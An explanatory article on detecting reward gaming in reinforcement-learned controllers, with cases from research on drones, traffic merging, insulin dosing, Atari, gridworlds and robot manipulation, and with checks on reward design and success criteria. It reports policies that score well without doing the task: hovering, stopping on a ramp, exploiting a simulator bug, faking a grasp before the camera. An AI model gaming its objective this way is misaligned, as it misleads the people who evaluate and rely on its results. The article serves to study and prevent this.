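# Detecting reward gaming in learned control policies with several evaluation metrics

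## What a learned control policy is and what it means to game its reward

Reward gaming is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a trained system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Engineers use this method to train controllers for robots, vehicles, aircraft, traffic signals and drug dosing, often because a good control rule is hard to write by hand. Reward gaming is difficult to detect from the score alone, because training has raised that same score. Evaluators therefore measure the same behaviour in several ways and check whether the measurements disagree.

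### A drone that has to land

A *control policy* is the rule that turns observations into commands. For example, the computer on a small four-rotor drone that has to land on a pad reads a set of observations (position relative to the pad, velocity, tilt, battery charge) ten times a second, and the policy turns them into a thrust command for each motor. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network, and training sets the network's weights. Some policies always give the same command for the same observation. Others assign a probability to each possible command and draw one at random, so that training includes commands that would otherwise never come up.

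One flight, from a starting state to its end, is an *episode*. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for this kind of training, built around two operations. A reset puts the drone in a starting state, and a step carries out one command and returns the next observation and a reward. An episode ends in *termination* when the system reaches a certain state, which here means that the drone touches the pad, hits the ground somewhere else, or leaves the permitted airspace. It ends in *truncation* when it reaches a time limit, here 60 seconds, or 600 steps. A flight that reaches this limit without landing or crashing is a *timeout*.

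The *reward* is the number that the policy receives at each step of training. Suppose the designers reason that a drone must get over the pad before it can land, and so give it 1 point for every step it spends in the air within a metre of the pad, 50 points for touching down on it, minus 50 for a crash, and nothing otherwise. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

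G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, while with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead (ten seconds for the drone) gets about 37% of its full weight. Training aims to maximize the policy's average return over many starting states.

Now let the drone arrive just under a metre above the pad, ten seconds into the flight, with 500 steps left. It could descend at once, which takes 20 steps and then earns the landing bonus. It could hold its position until time runs out. Or it could hover and touch down on the very last step. Counted from that moment, the returns are:

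| Discount factor | Land at once | Hover to the time limit | Hover, land on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 500 | 549 |
| 0.99 | 59.1 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| 0.95 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The reward works as the designers hoped when the discount factor is 0.95. Raising it to 0.99 makes hovering score 40 points more than landing, with the same rewards. *A Multimodal Learning-based Approach for Autonomous Landing of UAV* (2024) also uses 0.99, but with a different landing reward.

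These figures also depend on how the training algorithm treats the time limit. After a termination, as Towers and colleagues explain, there is no further reward to collect, so the algorithm values the future at zero. After a truncation, it adds an estimate of what the policy would have earned had the episode continued. With that estimate included, endless hovering is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99, slightly more than the last-second landing. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task, which call for a policy that can observe the remaining time, from those used in training only to vary the drone's experience. A drone that cannot observe the remaining time could hardly time a last-second landing.

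Published landing rewards use different methods to stop a drone from collecting reward by hovering. *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Multi-Rotor Landing on Moving Platforms* (2023) rewards *reductions* in distance, relative velocity and pitch angle, so a drone that stays still relative to the platform gets nothing from these terms. It also subtracts reward as time passes, and a flight that reaches the time limit receives the same terminal reward as one that strays too far. The 2024 landing paper gives 400 points for a successful landing and subtracts 200 times the distance to the pad for a landing outside it. All the weights in the moving-platform reward were chosen by experiment, since the landing task itself doesn't determine them.

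### Reward, metric and constraint

Engineers who work on learned controllers use three kinds of number that look alike when written down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a reward as a training signal, a metric as a claim made in evaluation, and a constraint as a non-negotiable requirement. The drone's energy use can be any of the three, and the designers would write it differently in each case.

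The reward subtracts a penalty for energy use, say 0.01 points per joule, which a policy can offset with points from other terms in the sum. A policy that uses an extra 1,000 joules loses ten points, but it can recover them by hovering for ten more steps (ignoring discounting). The points have no meaning outside training. Multiplying every reward by seven would leave the best policy unchanged, so a prospective user of the drone can learn very little from a return of 59.1.

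The energy metric could be the mean number of joules used per flight over, for instance, 200 flights from random starting points in winds of up to five metres per second. It has physical units and stated conditions, so another team can repeat the measurement. The most common metric for a landing task is the *success rate*, the share of episodes that meet a *success criterion*. For the drone, the criterion might be a touchdown within 30 centimetres of the pad's centre at no more than one metre per second. *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Multi-Rotor Landing on Moving Platforms* defines its goal state similarly, with one tolerance for position and one for velocity, and leaves the other two state variables free.

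If energy is a constraint, every flight must touch down with at least 20% of the battery's charge left. A landing with 15% left breaks this rule, however accurate it is. The designers would also treat a ban on flying within two metres of a bystander as a constraint.

Bista warns that putting such a rule into the reward as a large penalty rarely gives a guarantee, because a policy may still accept a collision that loses it 100 points if it leads to more reward elsewhere. Suppose the drone loses 30 points for passing too close to a bystander, but a shortcut over the bystander's head gets it to the pad four seconds sooner. Those four seconds give it 40 more steps of hovering, worth 40 points, so the shortcut's undiscounted return is ten points higher.

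The standard mathematical form for keeping the two apart is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It attaches a cost to each step alongside the reward and asks for the best policy among those that stay within a cost budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return, and J_C(π) its expected sum of costs. Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, it can permit some violations. If each intrusion on a bystander costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per flight, a policy that intrudes once in every hundred flights complies (again without discounting). A rule that no flight may break needs a check at every step, such as a filter that alters an unsafe command before it reaches the motors. One common training method raises the penalty for a violation for as long as the policy exceeds its budget, and Bista notes that violations can continue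 while the penalty is still adjusting. Evaluators should count violations separately and not average them with the reward.

### Reward gaming

A policy games its reward when it scores well, on the reward or on an evaluation metric, without accomplishing the intended task. This is also called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. The hovering drone, for example, scored 99.3 points without landing. Its reward was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended task. The proxy gave points for being near the pad, but the designers wanted the drone on it. A proxy can also go wrong by omitting part of the task or measuring it badly. Hovering also lets the drone avoid crashing, which makes it an instance of *failure avoidance*.

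To make the idea precise, theorists suppose a *true reward* that captures the intended task perfectly. Nobody has such a function for a real drone, or they would train on it. The supposition does allow exact definitions, though, and the ones on offer differ in ways that matter to an evaluator. The loosest, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), is that the policy performs well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

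J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The condition means that the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders. The drone's reward meets it when π lands immediately, π′ hovers, and γ is 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that, across the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's expected return being linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and command. Finite sets of policies do allow exceptions. Two reward functions also count as hackable even if they rank only one pair of policies in opposite orders. Still, a designer generally can't expect to write a simplified reward that no policy could game.

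Hackability is a property of two reward functions and, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, does not establish whether the trained policy does any harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests the policy itself. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some *base policy*, such as typical human driving. For the drone, the base policy could be a human pilot or an existing autopilot. A drone that only hovers clearly earns less true reward than either. The drone that waits 48 seconds and then lands in the last two is a harder case, because it does land. Whether it has gamed its reward depends on whether the designers wanted a prompt landing, which the evaluator cannot determine from the flight data.

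The formal literature also covers *reward tampering*, in which a policy corrupts the process that generates the reward. For example, a drone might fly in a way that makes its height sensor misread. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between it and other gaming somewhat imprecise.

Reward gaming is closely related to Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the law to training and predicts that optimising a proxy will at first improve performance on the true objective, until the two are no longer correlated and further optimisation makes that performance worse. The drone's proximity points fit this pattern, since they help while the drone is learning to find the pad but do harm once it can find it.

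A policy can game its reward without intending to, so an evaluator can ignore motive. Skalse and colleagues describe optimisation as a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards those with higher proxy reward. Early in training, the drone flies mostly at random. It happens to linger near the pad in some flights, and these score better than flights in which it drifts away, so the next update to the network makes lingering a little more frequent. After many thousands of updates, the drone hovers steadily. The designers wanted it to land, but that goal affects training only through the reward they wrote, and the search finds whatever behaviour earns a high reward.

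Reward gaming can be detected with *complementary metrics*, which are chosen so that behaviour that inflates one of them worsens another. This is possible because a shortcut usually has a drawback that some other metric can measure. The hovering drone has an excellent crash rate and mean distance from the pad, but a success rate of zero. The last-second lander has a perfect success rate, but it does poorly on flight time and energy use. A drone that cuts its motors a metre up would do very well on time and energy but poorly on touchdown speed. Bista describes a similar case, in which a drone collects a coverage reward by hovering near its users while its battery drains dangerously low, and recommends plotting task metrics that are not part of the reward. However, if a shortcut only worsens something that nobody measures, such as noise or motor wear, every metric can still look good.

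## Compare the success criterion with the intended task

Evaluators can find many gaps between a score and a task before they run any policy. They write down what the designers want, compare it with the success criterion, and look for behaviour that satisfies one but not the other. For example, suppose a drone is meant to deliver parcels, but its success criterion covers only the position and speed of its touchdown. A drone that lands gently on the pad and then tips over onto its parcel would meet the criterion, as would one that dropped the parcel on the way.

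### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort flawed proxies into three kinds and illustrate each with road traffic.

In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. A city might want short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration adds to carbon emissions. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, a policy can score well by burning a lot of fuel to save a few seconds. An evaluator can check for this by calculating how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of another in the reward. With a penalty of 0.01 points per joule and one point for each step near the pad, the drone gains from hovering there if each step uses less than 100 joules. The designers can then decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

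In *ontological misspecification*, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept. For example, congestion can mean a long average commute or a low average speed. The two usually occur together, so a designer might measure whichever is easier. The designer can check such a proxy by looking for a situation in which one occurs without the other.

A *scope* error occurs when the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways because it can't afford to monitor every road, a policy could improve the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets. For the drone, an energy meter that stops at touchdown would miss the energy the motors use while idling on the pad.

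### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues then trained policies on proxies of all three kinds in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic environment, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. The researchers designed nine proxies and the true reward paired with each.

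| Environment | Intended objective | Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Same | Uses velocity in place of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Same | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
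| Pandemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalizes health cost too little | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Points scored with smooth movement | Gives movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Includes a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

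The researchers varied how strongly training could optimise each proxy by changing the width and depth of the neural networks. The number of weights ranged over two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell suddenly at a certain network size and the policy's behaviour visibly changed. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. It was hard to predict these drops from the results of smaller networks, so the researchers also tested some simple detectors for suspicious policies.

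The four "no" entries in the table cover only the effect of larger networks, so those proxies may still fail under other changes. When Pan and colleagues trained for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweights movement, the true reward rose at first and then declined. Letting the autonomous cars control their acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward, with little change in the proxy reward. The researchers built every proxy to be wrong, so the count of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail.

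### A stopped car, extra insulin and a halted plane

The velocity proxy in the traffic environment is an example of a reasonable substitute that failed. An autonomous car has to join a highway from a ramp. Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies with large networks stopped the car on the ramp. Mean velocity rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to make room for it. But the mean commute became much longer because the stopped car was stuck.

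Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges and travels at 20 metres per second while the others slow to 22, the mean velocity is 21.9 metres per second and the mean commute is 46 seconds. If the ramp car stops, the others can travel at 25, and the mean velocity rises to 23.75. The mean commute also rises, to 53 seconds, if the stopped car's commute is counted as five minutes, when the simulation ends. But the median commute falls from 45 seconds to 40, so an evaluator who reported medians would miss the problem. Comparing the longest commute in each run would reveal it.

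In the glucose environment, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including both insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. The researchers took the point of view of a patient with little money. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might well prefer the lower risk, and for that patient the policy would be performing the intended task. The evaluator therefore has to establish whose preferences define the task before looking for a gap between the proxy and the true reward.

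The Riverraid proxy with a shooting penalty also rewarded the policy for staying alive, and the game score served as the true reward. This mostly worked, as larger networks manoeuvred better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. However, some policies exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. A halted plane survives without shooting, so it earns a high proxy reward. The overall result for this proxy was still "no fall in true reward", so an evaluator who read only that result would not have learned about the bug.

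### Why a good correlation is weak evidence

Showing that a proxy correlates with the true objective does not rule out reward gaming. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, once for the policy with the highest proxy reward and once for a policy from the first 1% of training. The two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even where gaming occurred. The correlation was lower for the fully trained policy than for the early one, but still high.

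The exception was the velocity proxy for the merging car, where the correlation was negative. Among the pairs the researchers examined, those with very high correlations showed no gaming, and those with negative correlations showed the most. A negative correlation is therefore a good reason to reject a proxy, but a positive one isn't enough to accept it.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that a correlation between the proxy and the true reward describes only the states and commands that a particular policy reaches. Outside those, the two can differ by any amount, and training may lead the policy there. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an entry ramp, so recordings of human traffic contain almost no evidence about how the reward scores this behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* confirmed the pattern in the traffic,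 pandemic and glucose environments and two new ones. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary base policy, but optimising the proxy produced a policy that did worse than the base policy on the true reward.

### Writing the exploit by hand

Evaluators can test a suspected gap more directly by writing the exploit themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a simulated robot that should carry dirt to a bin. Before any training, it compares two hand-coded policies. The "exploiter" conceals whatever dirt it is standing on, and the "honest" policy always delivers dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, with 40 steps in each, their scores were:

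| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The proxy doesn't distinguish between concealing dirt on the spot and carrying it across a room. This doesn't show which behavior training would produce, although concealing dirt is presumably easier to learn. The test needs two short programs and no training run, but it only covers exploits that somebody has thought of.

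Whether a policy finds a known exploit also depends on how it is trained. In one gridworld in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), gaming appeared only when the policy started from random weights. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments, including simulated robots. He reports that the frequency of gaming varied with how often the policy received a reward and how closely that reward matched the true objective. The finding is plausible, but automated detectors counted the cases, so any detection errors affect the reported frequencies.

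Researchers can study a gap between the reward and the intended task under controlled conditions by creating one deliberately. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added spurious sources of reward to three standard simulated robots (an arm, a four-legged walker and a two-legged runner) to imitate tampering or faulty sensors. It reports each policy's true performance separately from the return that the policy observed. It also trains a comparison policy on the true reward, which provides a benchmark for how much a flawed reward reduces task performance. An evaluator of a real system has no such benchmark, but can still report the training return next to a direct measure of the task.

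### What a second metric can add

The theorem by Skalse and colleagues limits how much adding a second metric can help when one proxy has a gap. It shows that two rewards are hackable, meaning that they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies alike. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and commands, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means the set includes a policy whose command probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set.

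The set of all policies that choose commands from the current state alone meets this condition. So do two smaller sets that might have looked safer, one containing only policies whose return is within some margin of the best possible and the other containing only nearly deterministic policies. The theorem therefore still applies even if an engineer assumes that training will find a good policy, or one with very little randomness.

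The result is different for a finite set of policies in which at least two differ in how often they visit some combination of state and command. Every reward then forms an unhackable pair with another reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently without ranking them all equal.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a household robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms (attic, bedroom and kitchen), so it has eight possible policies. Its owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching policies never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

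The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot must either always clean a room or always skip it. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room on some days and skip it on others. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns an average of 1 point on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The second policy is therefore worse on the proxy but better on the true reward, as the theorem predicts.

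How an evaluator uses the second metric matters a lot. A weighted sum of two rewards is itself a reward, so the theorem applies to it too. Unless the sum ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, it will put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

Reporting the metrics side by side works better. Suppose the owner checks the attic and the bedroom separately. The attic-only robot beats the robot that cleaned the bedroom and kitchen on the attic metric but loses to it on the bedroom metric, and this disagreement gives the owner a reason to look more closely. But if the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom beats a kitchen-only robot on both metrics, even though it earns less true reward (2.5 against 3). The metrics agree because neither covers the kitchen. The second metric should therefore cover whatever the first one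 omits, starting with the part that matters most.

Road testing provides a real example of such a pair. California requires developers of autonomous cars to report miles per *disengagement*, which occurs when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. It also requires a report on each collision, from which analysts sometimes calculate miles per collision. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a safety driver's choices can move these figures in opposite directions. A driver who takes over early lowers miles per disengagement and may raise miles per collision, so the two figures together give a somewhat clearer picture of safety than either alone.

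### Eight checks for a reward function

The same paper sets out eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to examine it more closely.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for *how* to behave, with no guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged |
| 2. Preference order | Two episodes that people and the reward rank in opposite orders |
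| 3. Risk tolerance | A reward that favours acting at an accident rate people would not accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Undesirable behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward aimed at improving the results of training |
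| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step |

Only the fourth requires a trained policy. The second takes a few lines of arithmetic, as the reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can show. As Knox and colleagues record it, the reward at each step is

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

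Each Δ is a change since the last step: Δd in distance travelled along the route (metres), Δv in speed (km/h), Δc in collision damage (on a scale from 0 to 1), Δs in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk, and Δo in the share that overlaps the opposite lane.

Suppose one car never leaves its parking space and another drives halfway along a one-kilometre route and crashes. Most people would prefer that the car stayed parked. Without discounting, the parked car's return is 0. The other car earns 500 points for distance and perhaps two more for speed, then loses at most 0.00002 points for the crash, even if the car is destroyed. That penalty equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

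Another problem with the formula is that its sidewalk term responds only to changes in overlap. A car therefore loses two points when it mounts the sidewalk, loses nothing more while it drives along it, and gets the two points back when it returns to the road.

The lane term fails the first check. Knox and colleagues classify a penalty for overlapping the opposite lane as *reward shaping*, extra reward that hints at good behaviour to speed up learning. Staying in lane is usually sensible, but the designers want the car to arrive safely, and sometimes it has to cross the line to avoid a pedestrian.

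The third check asks at what accident rate the reward becomes indifferent between driving and staying put. If p is the probability of success at that point, then

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return. Another reward in the review, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Suppose that a crossing takes ten seconds and a crash happens halfway through. A successful crossing is then worth 0.5 and a crash −10.25. A car that waits out the 20-second time limit gets −1. Solving for p gives 0.86, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on 13% of its attempts. The same task has a 60-second limit when something blocks the car's view. Waiting now costs 3 points, and the break-even crash rate rises from 14% to 33%. A longer time limit has made the reward more tolerant of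 crashes, in exactly the situations where the car sees least. This is one reason for the eighth check, which asks for the ending conditions as well as the reward.

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping. Of the nine rewards whose returns they could estimate, seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing video game, which the researchers say shouldn't be held to real-world standards. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions.

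One reason to use a small crash penalty in training is that a policy that has barely started to learn crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can begin with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. Even if training needs a lenient penalty, evaluation doesn't, so evaluators don't need to copy the training penalty into their metric.

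Metrics can fail these checks too, including the average share of the route that a car completes. If one service always drops its passengers halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, both score 50%. Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels, as would most commuters.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Eight of the driving papers' author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a first version, trained a policy on it, and adjusted the terms until they liked the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and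 thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers first trained policies on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the policies did the actual task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects in a test of 107 rewards. One reward led to a task score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

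They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task in at least one layout, so even a perfect learner would have done something else there. One participant reasoned that avoiding thirst was more important than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Like the hovering drone's designers, this participant and most of the others (83% in all) judged how good each state was in isolation, without considering how points would add up over an episode.

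Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted it, meaning that one of their earlier attempts did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose because it ignores the algorithm the participant chose, and the study covers only one small grid world. Still, the results suggest caution about the common argument that a reward must be sound because it produced a good policy. The policy is evidence about one combination of reward, algorithm and settings, so the evaluator should repeat the checks whenever the team changes any of them.

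### A flawed score or a loose environment

Comparing the criterion with the task can also show that the criterion is fine and the problem lies elsewhere. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning and divides reward gaming into two overlapping categories. In the first, the score is flawed, and the policy earns it in ways that the scoring rules allow but that miss the goal. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment permits something its designers never intended.

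In one task with a flawed score, people judged whether a robot claw had grasped an object by watching video from a single camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. An evaluator could have anticipated the problem by asking what a failed grasp might look like from that angle. A sensor reading that showed whether the object had left the table would have been a useful second metric.

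The second example is a simulated humanoid that has to move forward. Its standard environment ends the episode when the torso drops below a certain height. One team removed that rule to see what would happen while they were collecting as many different gaits as they could, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value near zero was impossible, but the humanoid fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with almost no foot contact. It did move forward, as the measure of progress required. That measure had not needed to include a requirement to walk because the height rule had enforced walking.

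In Pan and colleagues, the stopped car belongs in the first category and the halted plane in the second. This distinction helps to decide on the repair. The traffic designers need to measure commute time. The owners of the plane simulator need to fix the bug, because a new reward might leave it in place for another policy to exploit. Some cases need both repairs, such as the simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe. The game took place on an endless plain, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it for ever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it.

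## Measure accuracy and completion

If the success criterion covers only touchdown, a drone passes even if it bounces off the pad or flies over a bystander on its way down. Evaluators can exclude both cases by specifying how long the result must last and what must not happen along the way. They also need to measure accuracy separately from completion, because a policy can be very precise in the few episodes it completes.

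### Making success hard to fake

A criterion needs a *tolerance*, the largest error that still counts as success, and the task should determine its size. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) counts a simulated reach as successful if the fingertips and wrists stay within an average of 15 centimetres of their goal positions for about a second. Success by this criterion shows that a hand can get near an object, but it is weak evidence that the hand could pick up a cup, because 15 centimetres is wider than most cups.

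Any cut-off will also separate some episodes that look alike. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that checks simulated robots against written specifications and records how far each episode was from passing or failing. In one task, an arm had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One placement passed by 0.056 millimetres and another failed by 14.9 millimetres, although both puddings were just inside the basket. In another task, a policy had to put two mugs on two plates, and five of its 50 attempts were scored as failures. All five were within four millimetres of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates. Counting them as successes raises the policy's score from 90% to 100%, level with a competitor that had seemed better. An evaluator who records these margins can plot the success rate against the tolerance to see whether a comparison depends on the exact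 cut-off.

The end state should also be stable. *ManipScope* (2026) counts an object as placed only if it is in the right location, touching its support and moving at less than 0.08 metres per second, with the gripper open. It records success as soon as these conditions are first met together. A swinging object is briefly still at the end of each swing, so a metric needs a minimum holding time as well as a speed limit. *SafeManip* (2026) also requires the gripper to be more than a centimetre from the object. It checks that the object has left the region around the gripper, so an arm that opens its fingers and immediately catches the object again gets no credit for the release.

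Some requirements apply to the whole episode. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) requires a robot handling jelly to lift it, return it and let go without damaging it at any point. The ban on the drone flying within two metres of a bystander must also be checked throughout the flight, because a drone sitting on the pad looks the same whether or not it broke the rule.

Evaluators can test a success rule before they apply it to a policy. *DexEngine* (2026), which turns human demonstrations into robot data, evaluates a scene only if the reference motion passes the rule and an object held still at its starting point fails it. The first check catches rules that are impossible to satisfy, and the second catches rules that a robot could satisfy by doing nothing.

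A strict success rule can also reject good episodes. In one task in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), a robot passes a cube from its right gripper to its left. The task's stricter success rule generally requires the left gripper to hold the cube alone for half a second, within two seconds of the first apparent success. One policy had 183 apparent successes that failed this rule, but in 120 of them the robot still held the cube ten seconds later, so those handovers were slow rather than unsuccessful. The researchers therefore added a check that lets the policy continue for five or ten seconds and then tests whether the cube is held throughout the last half second.

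### When touching the goal was enough

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) tested how requiring a policy to stay at its goal changes what it learns. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to reach a target position in episodes of 1,000 steps. The *success rate* was the share of episodes in which the humanoid entered the goal region at least once, and *goal occupancy* was the average number of steps it spent there. A training setting, k, determined how many consecutive steps in the region counted as reaching the goal.

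With k = 1, touching the goal was enough to count as a success. The success rate rose from below 40% with four-layer networks to 100% with 32 layers, but goal occupancy remained negligible at every size. The humanoid had learned to lunge at the target at full speed and fell over when it arrived. As with the merging cars in Pan and colleagues, larger networks improved the score without improving the behaviour it was supposed to represent. With k = 32 and the largest network, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the goal.

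A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target behaved similarly. With k = 1, its success rate reached about 90% while its occupancy stayed near zero, because it hit the cube so hard that the cube passed straight through the target. Setting k to 20 fixed this. But a four-legged robot in a maze did well even with k = 1. It ran slightly past the target, turned round and stayed at the target for more than 800 steps.

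The necessary holding time depends on the system, so an evaluator shouldn't copy one from a different task. The researchers estimated the probability that a robot that had held the goal for k steps would be outside the goal region at a later step. In networks with 16 layers, k = 4 was enough to reduce this probability from about 1 to 0.3 for the arm. For the humanoid, it stayed near 1 up to k = 8 and was still 0.43 at k = 32, because a humanoid has to keep balancing, while a cube stays in place on its own.

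Goal occupancy also mixes speed with stability. If T is the average number of steps a policy takes to complete its first hold, H is the length of the episode and p is the highest probability of being outside the goal at any later step, then

occupancy ≥ (1 − p)(H − T)

In a 1,000-step episode, a policy with T = 400 that never leaves the goal has a guaranteed occupancy of 600, and so does one with T = 200 and p = 0.25. Reporting arrival times and departures separately is better, because a user may care much more about one than the other.

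Many evaluations end the episode at the first success, so they miss what the policy does next. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 successful episodes of the two-mug task and let the policy continue for one more second. The goal condition held for the full second in only 16 of them. In one of the other 31, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 millimetres. Some of the 31 may have gone on to a proper placement, but one second is too short to show this.

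### Five measures of tracking error

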